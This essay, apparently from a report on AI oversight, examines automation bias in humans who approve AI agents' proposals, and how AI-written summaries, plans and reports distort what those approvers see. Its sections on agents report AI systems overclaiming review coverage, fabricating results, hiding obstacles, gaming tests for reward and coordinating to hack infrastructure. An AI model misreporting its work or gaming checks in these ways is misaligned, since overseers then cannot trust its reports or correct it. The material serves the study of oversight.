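The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computerised aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

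Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

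On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain these errors. They relied on it more than their own estimate justified.

Professional pilots also acted against their stated beliefs. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them that they could check five other indicators of fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking approvers how they review proposals is therefore a poor way to learn what they do.

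### Why people stop checking

One cause is that people shift their attention elsewhere. The joystick task needed constant attention and the gauges seldom did, so it was natural to leave the gauges to the aid. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But students with the aid tracked no better with the joystick than students without it, and they reported putting in as much effort. People can apparently stop watching the gauges without feeling that they have relaxed.

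Skitka compares this to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, with the computer as a member of the group. If so, a second person might not help much. Her team tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Training that explained the two errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. A committee of approvers may offer less protection than its size suggests if each member assumes that the agents or another member has checked.

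Anchoring, by contrast, can affect someone who does look at the evidence. A first answer becomes the starting point for a person's own judgement, and later evidence moves that judgement less than it should. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier research, notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The research lead's two-page summary ends with a recommendation to proceed. If she reads that recommendation before the trial results, she may treat mixed results as broadly good with a few exceptions. Without it, she might have started from the exceptions.

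A good record also makes checking seem wasteful. In the earlier invented example, a careful approver with an 80% detection rate correctly refuses 8 of 200 proposals, so she has to review 25 to find one flaw. If the agents improve until only 2 proposals in 200 are flawed, she has to review 125. Each time she reviews a proposal carefully and finds nothing, she learns that she could have skipped the review. Skipping reviews is more tempting when checking is hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. An approver can check a gauge in a second but may need another trial run to check a claim about a new reward.

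The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people in simulated cockpits who perceived themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to the bias. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) later tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did make fewer errors, but this was found only in an analysis after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. These results give little reason to expect that putting the research lead's name on the approval form will make her read the logs, though it does make her responsible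 for the run.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine offers a closer comparison than flight, because doctors judge complicated evidence and often disagree about it. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists also saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

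| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital could have learned little from ordinary cases about which radiologists could resist a wrong suggestion. The same would be true of approvers whose agents usually submit sound proposals.

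In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings pointed to aneurysms that were not there. For the scans with these false markings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that automation bias doesn't affect experts, and it did affect the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study.

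Language models give advice in a different form, since they can present a diagnosis with an argument for it in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows how much wrong advice from a language model can affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unmodified, and half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors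 for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

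These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. The loss among those who read the flawed advice was therefore probably larger. The training may have helped, but every participant had received it, so the trial can't measure how much.

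The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct advice gave the first group rather than from harm to the second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline. This makes it more likely that the physicians in Pakistan were misled as well as deprived of help.

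*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The trial compared the clinical notes of physicians who had PreA's assistance with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This similarity does not rule out automation bias, although the researchers regard it as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. A physician who copies a correct diagnosis writes much the same note as one who reaches it independently, so the researchers would have needed to examine the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

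### Programmers judging AI-written checks

Reviewing code is closer to what the research lead does. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are short lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. Some software researchers hope that people could review a few assertions about what AI-written code must do instead of reading all the code. This only works if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

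Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and one assertion about its result. Language models had written the assertions, and about half were wrong. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repetition. A wrong assertion compared the result with a list that could contain repetitions. If the first list contained 1 twice and the second contained it once, the assertion would fail even though the function's answer was correct. The line doesn't look odd, so a reader has to think of a case with a repeated number to see the problem.

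The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, at roughly 4 out of 5. Explanatory comments written by a model gave no overall benefit.

Measured as approvers, these programmers had a detection rate of 49% and a false refusal rate of 26%. If an approver had the same rates and 5% of proposals were flawed, about 3.5% of the approved proposals would be flawed, compared with 1.2% for the careful approver in the earlier example. The programmers were not rubber-stamping, since their decisions depended on whether the assertion was sound, but the dependence was weak. Their confidence would not have helped a manager decide which judgements to recheck.

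Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten developers to think aloud while they judged assertions. The developers often compared each clause of an assertion with the documentation. This method can miss an error when every clause matches some phrase in the documentation but the assertion as a whole is wrong. The research lead runs the same risk if she checks that each part of the new reward corresponds to a sentence in the summary without asking what the parts reward together.

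The experiment did not include assertions written by people, so it can't separate deference to a machine from the ordinary difficulty of reading someone else's code. The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, models several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on functions this simple, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to see.

Mitchell and colleagues describe shortcuts experienced developers take when overseeing coding agents. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and some assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The second shortcut is especially risky in AI development, where a model may have learned to get its reward by tampering with tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that routine decisions encourage quick, habitual thinking, and that people do not easily switch to slower analysis in the middle of a task.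 An approver who has accepted twenty minor code changes in a morning may review the next one just as quickly, even if it alters the reward.

### From short tests to a training run

None of these experiments involved anyone approving a training run for a leading AI model. Most gave participants seconds or minutes for each judgement, on tasks whose correct answers the researchers already knew. Even the studies of language models in medicine mostly rely on written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. The exact error rates should not be applied to an AI company.

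Unlike the participants, the research lead can take several days, consult colleagues and order another trial, and she has more at stake than a student earning course credit. But Skitka's students had gauges they knew to be infallible, whereas the logs and scores that might contradict the agents' recommendation came from experiments the agents ran. She also has to decide for herself what would count as a sign that the new reward is unsafe, while the students had an unambiguous standard to compare with the advice.

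The experiments also contained many more errors than an approver might expect from capable agents. The flight aid was wrong on 12% of events, the mammogram suggestions on 30% of the later cases, and the altered recommendations in the Pakistani trial on half, so participants had frequent reminders that the machine could fail. An approver whose agents are wrong on one proposal in a hundred may go months without such a reminder.

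### Rarer flaws and lower detection

In 2005 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is now called the low-prevalence effect. Someone who seldom finds a target may stop searching sooner, and may also want stronger evidence before reporting one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that if an AI system sorts mammograms by expected risk, radiologists may subconsciously change how suspicious a mammogram must look before they flag it, because the share of cancers in their reading list has changed.

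Reviewing a proposal differs from visual search, but in both tasks people would need stronger evidence to report a problem when problems are rare. Suppose the research lead considers approving a flawed proposal twelve times as bad as refusing a sound one. She should then refuse any proposal with more than about an 8% chance of being flawed. She notices a warning sign, such as an unexplained jump in one score, that is six times as common in flawed proposals as in sound ones. If 5% of all proposals are flawed, the sign raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 24%, and she refuses. If only 1% are flawed, the same sign raises the chance to about 6%, and she approves.

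Standard signal detection theory extends this to all the evidence she might see. It assumes that her review gives each proposal a level of suspicion, that suspicion follows one bell curve for sound proposals and another, higher one for flawed proposals, and that she refuses anything above a threshold. With the curves spaced to give the careful approver's rates of 80% and 10%, the best threshold rises when flaws become rarer:

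| Flawed proposals in 200 | Threshold | Detection rate | False refusal rate | Flawed approved | Sound refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | original | 80% | 10% | 2 | 19 |
| 2 | original | 80% | 10% | 0.4 | about 20 |
| 2 | adjusted | 53% | 2% | about 1 | about 4 |

The approver's detection rate drops from 80% to 53%, although she is as attentive and skilled as before. Changing her threshold is sensible if the remaining flaws are no worse than the old ones. If missing each remaining flaw does about five times as much harm, she should keep her original threshold and accept the extra false refusals.

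Her detection rate can also fall without any change in her threshold, because better agents probably eliminate the obvious flaws first. Suppose that eight of the original ten flaws were obvious and two were subtle, and that she caught 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. Once the agents stop making the obvious mistakes, her detection rate falls to 20%. The agents now submit 80% fewer flawed proposals, but the expected number she approves falls only from 2 to 1.6, because she would have caught nearly all the obvious ones anyway.

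In both calculations, the company still ends up with fewer flawed runs when its agents are more reliable. The danger is that it will keep relying on a detection rate the approver achieved when the agents were worse.

### When agreement is reasonable

People who defer to a machine that is usually right may be acting rationally. Skitka's students averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it, so a student who wanted the highest score was right to use it. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the twelve it got wrong.

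The example of the invented approvers supports the same objection. Someone who accepts all 200 proposals makes 190 correct decisions, more than the careful approver's 179. The careful approver wrongly refuses 19 sound proposals and accepts 2 flawed ones.

But a company does not employ an approver to maximise that number. The careful approver stops 8 flawed runs and makes 19 false refusals, which is worthwhile if a flawed run does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false refusal. A run whose reward teaches the successor to skip its own checks could easily do that much harm. If flawed runs did less harm than that, the company would do better to let the agents proceed without an approver, and it should then stop describing the signature as a form of control.

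Some reliance is also necessary, since nobody can recheck everything. Reliance is justified when it varies with the evidence of quality, so that a person trusts the machine less where it has done worse or where other information contradicts it. Skitka's students did not adjust their reliance in this way when they followed instructions that the gauges contradicted. The programmers did so partly, accepting 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. For AI agents, the evidence of quality differs by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, so an approver who accepts both kinds of work equally readily is not responding to that evidence.

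A short record of success supports only limited trust. The radiologists in the mammogram study had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, but a system that is wrong 10% of the time would get ten in a row right about a third of the time. Success on one kind of decision may also be weak evidence of success on another. If the agents have accurately predicted the speed and cost of forty runs, the research lead has good reason to trust their next cost estimate, but she has learned almost nothing about whether they can predict what a model will learn from a new reward.

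The agents' track record depends on how well people have checked their work. A cancer that a radiologist misses is usually discovered later, but a flaw in a trained model may never be, and an undiscovered flaw counts as a success for the agents. The less attentive approver in the earlier example accepted 180 proposals, 9 of them flawed. If only 2 of those flaws are ever found, the agents will appear to have been right about 99% of the time instead of 95%, and he will seem to have good reason to check even less.

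## Relying on summaries and recommendations written by AI

Even an approver who resists automation bias can judge only the evidence she receives. The trials behind the proposal to train a successor may have produced thousands of transcripts, but the research lead receives some scores, a two-page summary and a recommendation, and AI agents decided what to include in them. Her chance of detecting a flaw therefore depends on what the agents included as well as how carefully she reads.

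### From the logs to the recommendation

Suppose the agents tested the new reward by having a small model attempt 4,000 software tasks. The logs list the commands the model ran and the files it changed. They don't cover tasks and settings the agents never tried, so some of the evidence she would want does not exist.

A script then turns the logs into figures, such as the average number of steps per task and the share of tasks the model passed. An average doesn't show how a change came about. A 30% drop in steps can mean that the model worked slightly faster on every task, or that it worked as before but skipped the final checks. The agents also choose which figures to compute, which crashed attempts to exclude and which earlier trials to leave unmentioned.

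When the agents put the figures into words, they choose how firmly to state them. "Scores rose in three of four small trials" can become "the new reward improves scores", which omits the trial where scores did not rise and the small size of the trials. The recommendation reduces the results to the word "proceed" and adds the agents' judgement, which appears in no log, that the likely gain justifies the risk.

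A summary can also combine information from different stages of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a single report can cover several steps and refer to different files or earlier states of the work. Every sentence in the research lead's summary could be true of some version of the reward code, even if no trial used the version now in front of her.

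### Two runs with the same summary

The bonus for fewer steps shows how a flaw can disappear on the way to the approver. In a sound trial, the model learns to find the relevant file sooner. In a gamed trial, it earns the bonus by no longer testing its work before submitting it, and its pass rate rises anyway because some practice tasks closely resemble the evaluation questions. With invented figures, the two trials might look like this:

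| | Before the bonus | Sound trial | Gamed trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs: attempts in which the model tested its own work | 90% | 90% | 15% |
| Analysis: average steps per task | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Analysis: tasks passed | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| Summary | – | 30% fewer steps, pass rate up four points | 30% fewer steps, pass rate up four points |
| Recommendation | – | Proceed | Proceed |

The trials differ only in the first row, which the agents left out because they were reporting on speed and scores. The research lead therefore sees identical pages in both cases, and however often she rereads them, she has no reason to decide the cases differently. A more suspicious approver would do no better, because she would refuse the sound run as well.

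More often, the summaries of sound and flawed runs overlap but differ somewhat. Suppose that 90% of sound proposals and 70% of flawed ones arrive with a clean summary, and the rest have summaries that mention a problem. An approver who refuses every proposal whose summary mentions a problem has a detection rate of 30% and a false refusal rate of 10%. Given 10 flawed and 190 sound proposals, she approves 7 of the flawed ones and 171 of the sound ones, so 3.9% of what she approves is flawed, compared with 1.2% for the careful approver in the earlier example. She could catch more flawed proposals by also refusing some with clean summaries, but she would have to choose those at random. To reach a detection rate of 80%, she would have to refuse 74% of the sound proposals, or 141 of the 190.

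The general limit is easy to write down. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false refusal rate and *s* a possible summary, then any rule based on the summary alone satisfies

*d* − *f* ≤ ½ Σ |P(*s* | flawed) − P(*s* | sound)|,

where the sum covers every possible summary. The right-hand side is 0 if both kinds of run produce each summary equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. In the example it is 0.2, which matches the gap between 30% and 10%. Rewriting cannot raise the limit, because a summary made from the analysis alone can contain no more about the run than the analysis did. Someone has to go back to the logs to recover what the analysis dropped.

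### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Language models tend to broaden conclusions when they summarize evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned results about a specific group into general claims, changed past-tense findings to the present tense, or turned descriptions into advice. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they stated conclusions.

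On medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. When Peters and Chin-Yee told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, its rate of overgeneralisation on medical abstracts rose from 45% to 60%. They compared the summaries with the original texts and did not judge whether the broader claims were true, so some may have been. But an approver who asks for a summary of a trial needs to know what the trial found. If the summary turns those findings into advice, the AI system has already made part of her decision.

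AI models can also easily drop hedges when they rewrite text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. In one case, a report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

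Belem and colleagues also fed the output back for further rewriting. One Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Both patterns are relevant to an AI company, where a result may pass from the agent that ran a trial to one that collects results and another that drafts the proposal. People also exaggerate findings, and Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that media outlets inflate about 30% of scientific ones. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tend to make stronger claims than the discussion in the same article, so an agent that reads only abstracts may start from an inflated version.

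Newer models still overstate what their sources support, though to very different degrees. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined AI-written reports that draw on many documents. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then graded how far the conclusion exceeded the evidence. Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions graded as materially overstated was 23% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

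An AI model did the grading, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact shares. Ordinary fact-checking can miss this kind of error because each cited document may support part of the conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

### What agents report about their own work

Those studies tested models on other people's research. A training proposal also includes the agents' account of their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such accounts directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and no instruction encouraged cheating. They counted a file as covered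 if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

Even by this lenient measure, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the unread files. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

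Agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Claims of full coverage were therefore true at most 47% of the time, even if every agent that covered all the files said so. These were short tasks, and companies may check important work more closely, but the research lead's proposal probably contains similar claims, such as that the agents searched all the practice tasks for copies of evaluation questions.

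Passing work between agents adds another opportunity for error. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." When the researchers required agents to delegate, coverage improved, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

AI agents' reports of their work can be unreliable, both in ordinary use and in research. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the failures users described involved an agent misrepresenting its actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. These complaints cannot show how often agents misrepresent their work overall, because people rarely post about accurate reports. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results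 in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also warns that evidence about research agents' honesty comes almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge.

None of these rates measures intent. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the recorded work, which can occur without intent to deceive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes other tests, in which agents met obstacles such as a file they could not download. Most did not tell the user, and many invented an answer or a substitute file. The research lead may be unable to tell from the proposal whether an error is honest or deliberate. The difference matters when she looks for other evidence, because an agent that has made an honest mistake will probably leave the contradiction in its logs, while one that misreports deliberately may also choose what to record.

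The research lead might ask the agents why they chose this reward, or read the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Smyth and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models' step-by-step explanations omitted what had driven the answer, and Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about agents' accounts of their actions. For example, the agents might write that they chose the bonus to save computing power, when they had tried twenty rewards and kept the one with the highest score. That could be a good argument for the bonus, but she would not know about the other nineteen rewards, and the best of twenty scores is more likely than a single score to result from luck or gaming.

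### Plans that stand in for the work

Many experienced users do not try to follow what an agent did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at least weekly. When reviewing an agent's output, the developers relied heavily on its plan and treated it as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. Checking a plan takes much less effort than checking code, and the developers had often spent time drafting the plan with the agent.

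Another developer, however, approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews show that the habit exists but not how common it is. The habit is riskier with a training proposal, because the agents may work for two weeks and change course several times.

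A final report may not reveal such changes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, recorded actions and final reports in 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to omit routine actions, but the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so developers could not use the amount of detail in a report to tell which sessions had gone wrong.

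They also sorted plans, actions and reports into the same six broad types of activity, such as reading, writing and running code. In general, the reports were no closer to the plan than to the work. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report leaned towards the plan. The categories are coarse and the study covers only coding, but the result suggests that comparing the report with the plan is least reliable when the agent has not followed the plan. Suppose the research lead's agents had planned to give the model the bonus only when it tested its work, but dropped this condition after a trial stalled. A report that followed the original plan would seem to confirm that the condition was still in place.

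Some AI researchers have described a similar distance from their own work. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote in a 2026 *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that people are becoming less able, and less willing, to take real responsibility for research done largely by models. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Selsam as saying that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world", and "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon. Roon wrote that staff have little choice but to use a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output, and that one or one and a half model generations earlier, people were still reading the code.

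These accounts come from two individuals, one in a warning about AI risk and the other in social media posts. They do not show how many of OpenAI's staff read code, or whether the people who approve large training runs read it. Selsam also cautions against overstating how much models speed up research, and lists interpreting ambiguous experiments among the remaining bottlenecks. If people still have to interpret the experiments, it matters a great deal whether they see the results themselves or read a model's description of them.

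### Framing, missing options and persuasion

Accurate statements can also steer a decision. The agents could describe the result of the trial in the earlier table as a four-point rise in tasks passed, a 14% fall in failures, or a remaining failure rate of one task in four. All three are correct, but the last is more likely to make the research lead ask which tasks the model fails.

The choice of options can have a larger effect. Suppose that giving the bonus only when the model has tested its own work would preserve most of the gain in speed. If the proposal compares only the unconditional bonus and the old reward, the research lead may choose the better of the two and never consider the safer version. A fact-checker would find nothing false in the proposal. The research lead has formal authority to change it, but she would have to think of the alternative herself.

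The agents may also argue well for what they recommend. Belem and colleagues cite growing evidence that people change their beliefs more when a model's output sounds more confident. A research lead who can demand the logs may be harder to sway than an ordinary user, but she should still give little weight to how well the case is written, since a model could probably write a convincing case for a flawed run too.

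The company could unintentionally make this worse by training its agents on which proposals people accept. The training would then reward whatever wins approval, which includes sound experiments but also confident wording and leaving out awkward results.

### When several AI systems agree

An approver who cannot read everything may ask other AI systems to check the proposal. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Similar answers justify less confidence if the two agents are likely to make the same mistakes.

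Suppose 5% of proposals are flawed, and an AI reviewer misses 20% of the flawed ones and rejects 10% of the sound ones. About 1.2% of the proposals it approves will be flawed. If three such reviewers err independently, only 0.06% of the proposals that all three approve will be flawed. But suppose all three overlook the same 15% of flawed proposals and err independently on the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% of flawed proposals overall, but now 1.1% of the proposals that all three approve are flawed, almost the same as with one reviewer. Every approved proposal has three approvals in both cases, so the company can't tell from the approvals whether its reviewers overlook the same flaws. Requiring all three approvals also raises the share of sound proposals rejected from 10% to 27%.

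AI systems that are copies of one model or learned from similar data can share blind spots. They can also influence one another. Smyth and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which agents meant to run in isolation coordinated to hack the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test.

An approver should be wary of treating reports from agents that can see each other's work as independent evidence. If one agent finds that it can skip the search for copied evaluation questions without penalty, the others may skip it too, and ten agents could all report that the data is clean when none of them checked.

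An AI reviewer can also be too lenient even when it has no contact with the agent it reviews. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether session logs supported the claims in agents' reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found 63 of the claims unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those. The sample was not representative of all claims, and they drew no conclusions about false claims from the model's verdicts.

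Disagreement between AI reviewers is more useful than agreement. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who have several agents draft a plan and use the disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions. If two reviewers give incompatible answers about whether a reward can be gamed, at least one is wrong, and the research lead knows where to look. If they agree, they may both be right or share the same error.

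### Why approvers still need summaries

Refusing to rely on summaries is unrealistic. At OpenAI, agents already run for more hours than the research staff work, and research leads relied on summaries even before AI wrote them.

Even a perfect reader cannot exceed the mathematical limit on a summary, but real readers do not extract everything from raw material. Suppose a perfect reader could use the logs to achieve a 95-point gap between the detection and false refusal rates, but the research lead has one day and achieves a 30-point gap. A summary with a limit of 70 points could serve her much better if she can absorb most of it.

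A summary can also direct her to the relevant evidence. If 2% of the 4,000 transcripts show the model skipping its checks and she reads 40 at random, she has a 55% chance of seeing at least one. If the agents pick out the 40 attempts in which the number of steps fell most, and skipping checks caused those falls, she will almost certainly see the problem. However, better presentation does not guarantee better judgement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which people found basic logs of agents' actions cumbersome to check, and in which an interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

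The length of a summary matters less than whether it would have been different if the run had been flawed. With one more line reporting that the model tested its own work in 15% of attempts, down from 90%, readers could have told the gamed trial from the sound one. The agents had this figure in their logs, but someone had to know to ask for it.

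## Time pressure and the volume of decisions

Checking logs takes time, and approvers have less time for each decision as AI agents produce more work. A research lead may know which figure is missing from a proposal to train a successor model, but she may never look for it if seven other proposals arrive the same week.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has 40 hours a week to review code and its engineers submit 40 changes a week, so each change gets an hour. The engineers then start using AI agents and submit 320 changes a week. If the team still has 40 hours, each change gets 7.5 minutes.

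If the reviewers insist on an hour per change, they finish 40 a week and the other 280 join a backlog. After four weeks 1,120 changes are waiting, which is 28 weeks of work. The team must then review less closely, review fewer changes, add reviewers or slow development.

To compare these choices, assume that 5% of changes are flawed and that a reviewer detects 80% of flaws in an hour but only 30% in 7.5 minutes. Leaving false refusals aside, an average week looks like this:

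| Response | Changes submitted | Reviewer hours | Flawed changes stopped | Flawed changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 40 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Review everything for 7.5 minutes | 320 | 40 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Review a random 40 for an hour, merge the rest unread | 320 | 40 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| Add reviewers | 320 | 320 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Slow down to 40 changes | 40 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

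Here, a quick look at every change catches more flaws than a close reading of a random eighth of them, and would still do so as long as it detected more than 10% of flaws. If a team could tell in advance which changes were risky, it would do better to spend its hours on those.

Adding reviewers means hiring seven more people, and slowing down means making 280 fewer changes a week. Managers would notice either one at once. Reviewing less closely or less often has no visible effect that week, so a team that never makes a deliberate choice will probably start doing one or the other.

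### Why review becomes the slowest step

Speeding up one part of a process doesn't speed up the other parts. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, the whole process takes five hours. If agents write eight times as fast, the total falls to an hour and a half, and review grows from a fifth of the total to two thirds. The whole process is only 3.3 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, it would be only five times as fast.

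In general, if review takes a share *r* of the original time and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so further gains can come only from faster review.

Anthropic applied this reasoning to itself in 2026. It expects its engineers to stop writing code once AI-written code is as good as theirs, and to review the AI's code instead. It predicted that if they cannot keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development." Anthropic reports in the same document that code review has already become a bottleneck inside the company.

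Anthropic has handed part of its code review to an automated Claude reviewer, which now reads proposed changes before they can enter the codebase. The company estimated that the tool would have flagged about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai service. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool is useful, but the rest would still have got through.

A visible backlog of 280 changes also adds to the pressure that colleagues may put on a careful approver.

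### Code review in open-source AI projects

AI companies publish little about how closely their staff review code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore studied public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their October 2026 paper covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. Of these, 1,278 belong to 179 prominent AI developers, and the other 857 are AI projects at 45 larger organisations.

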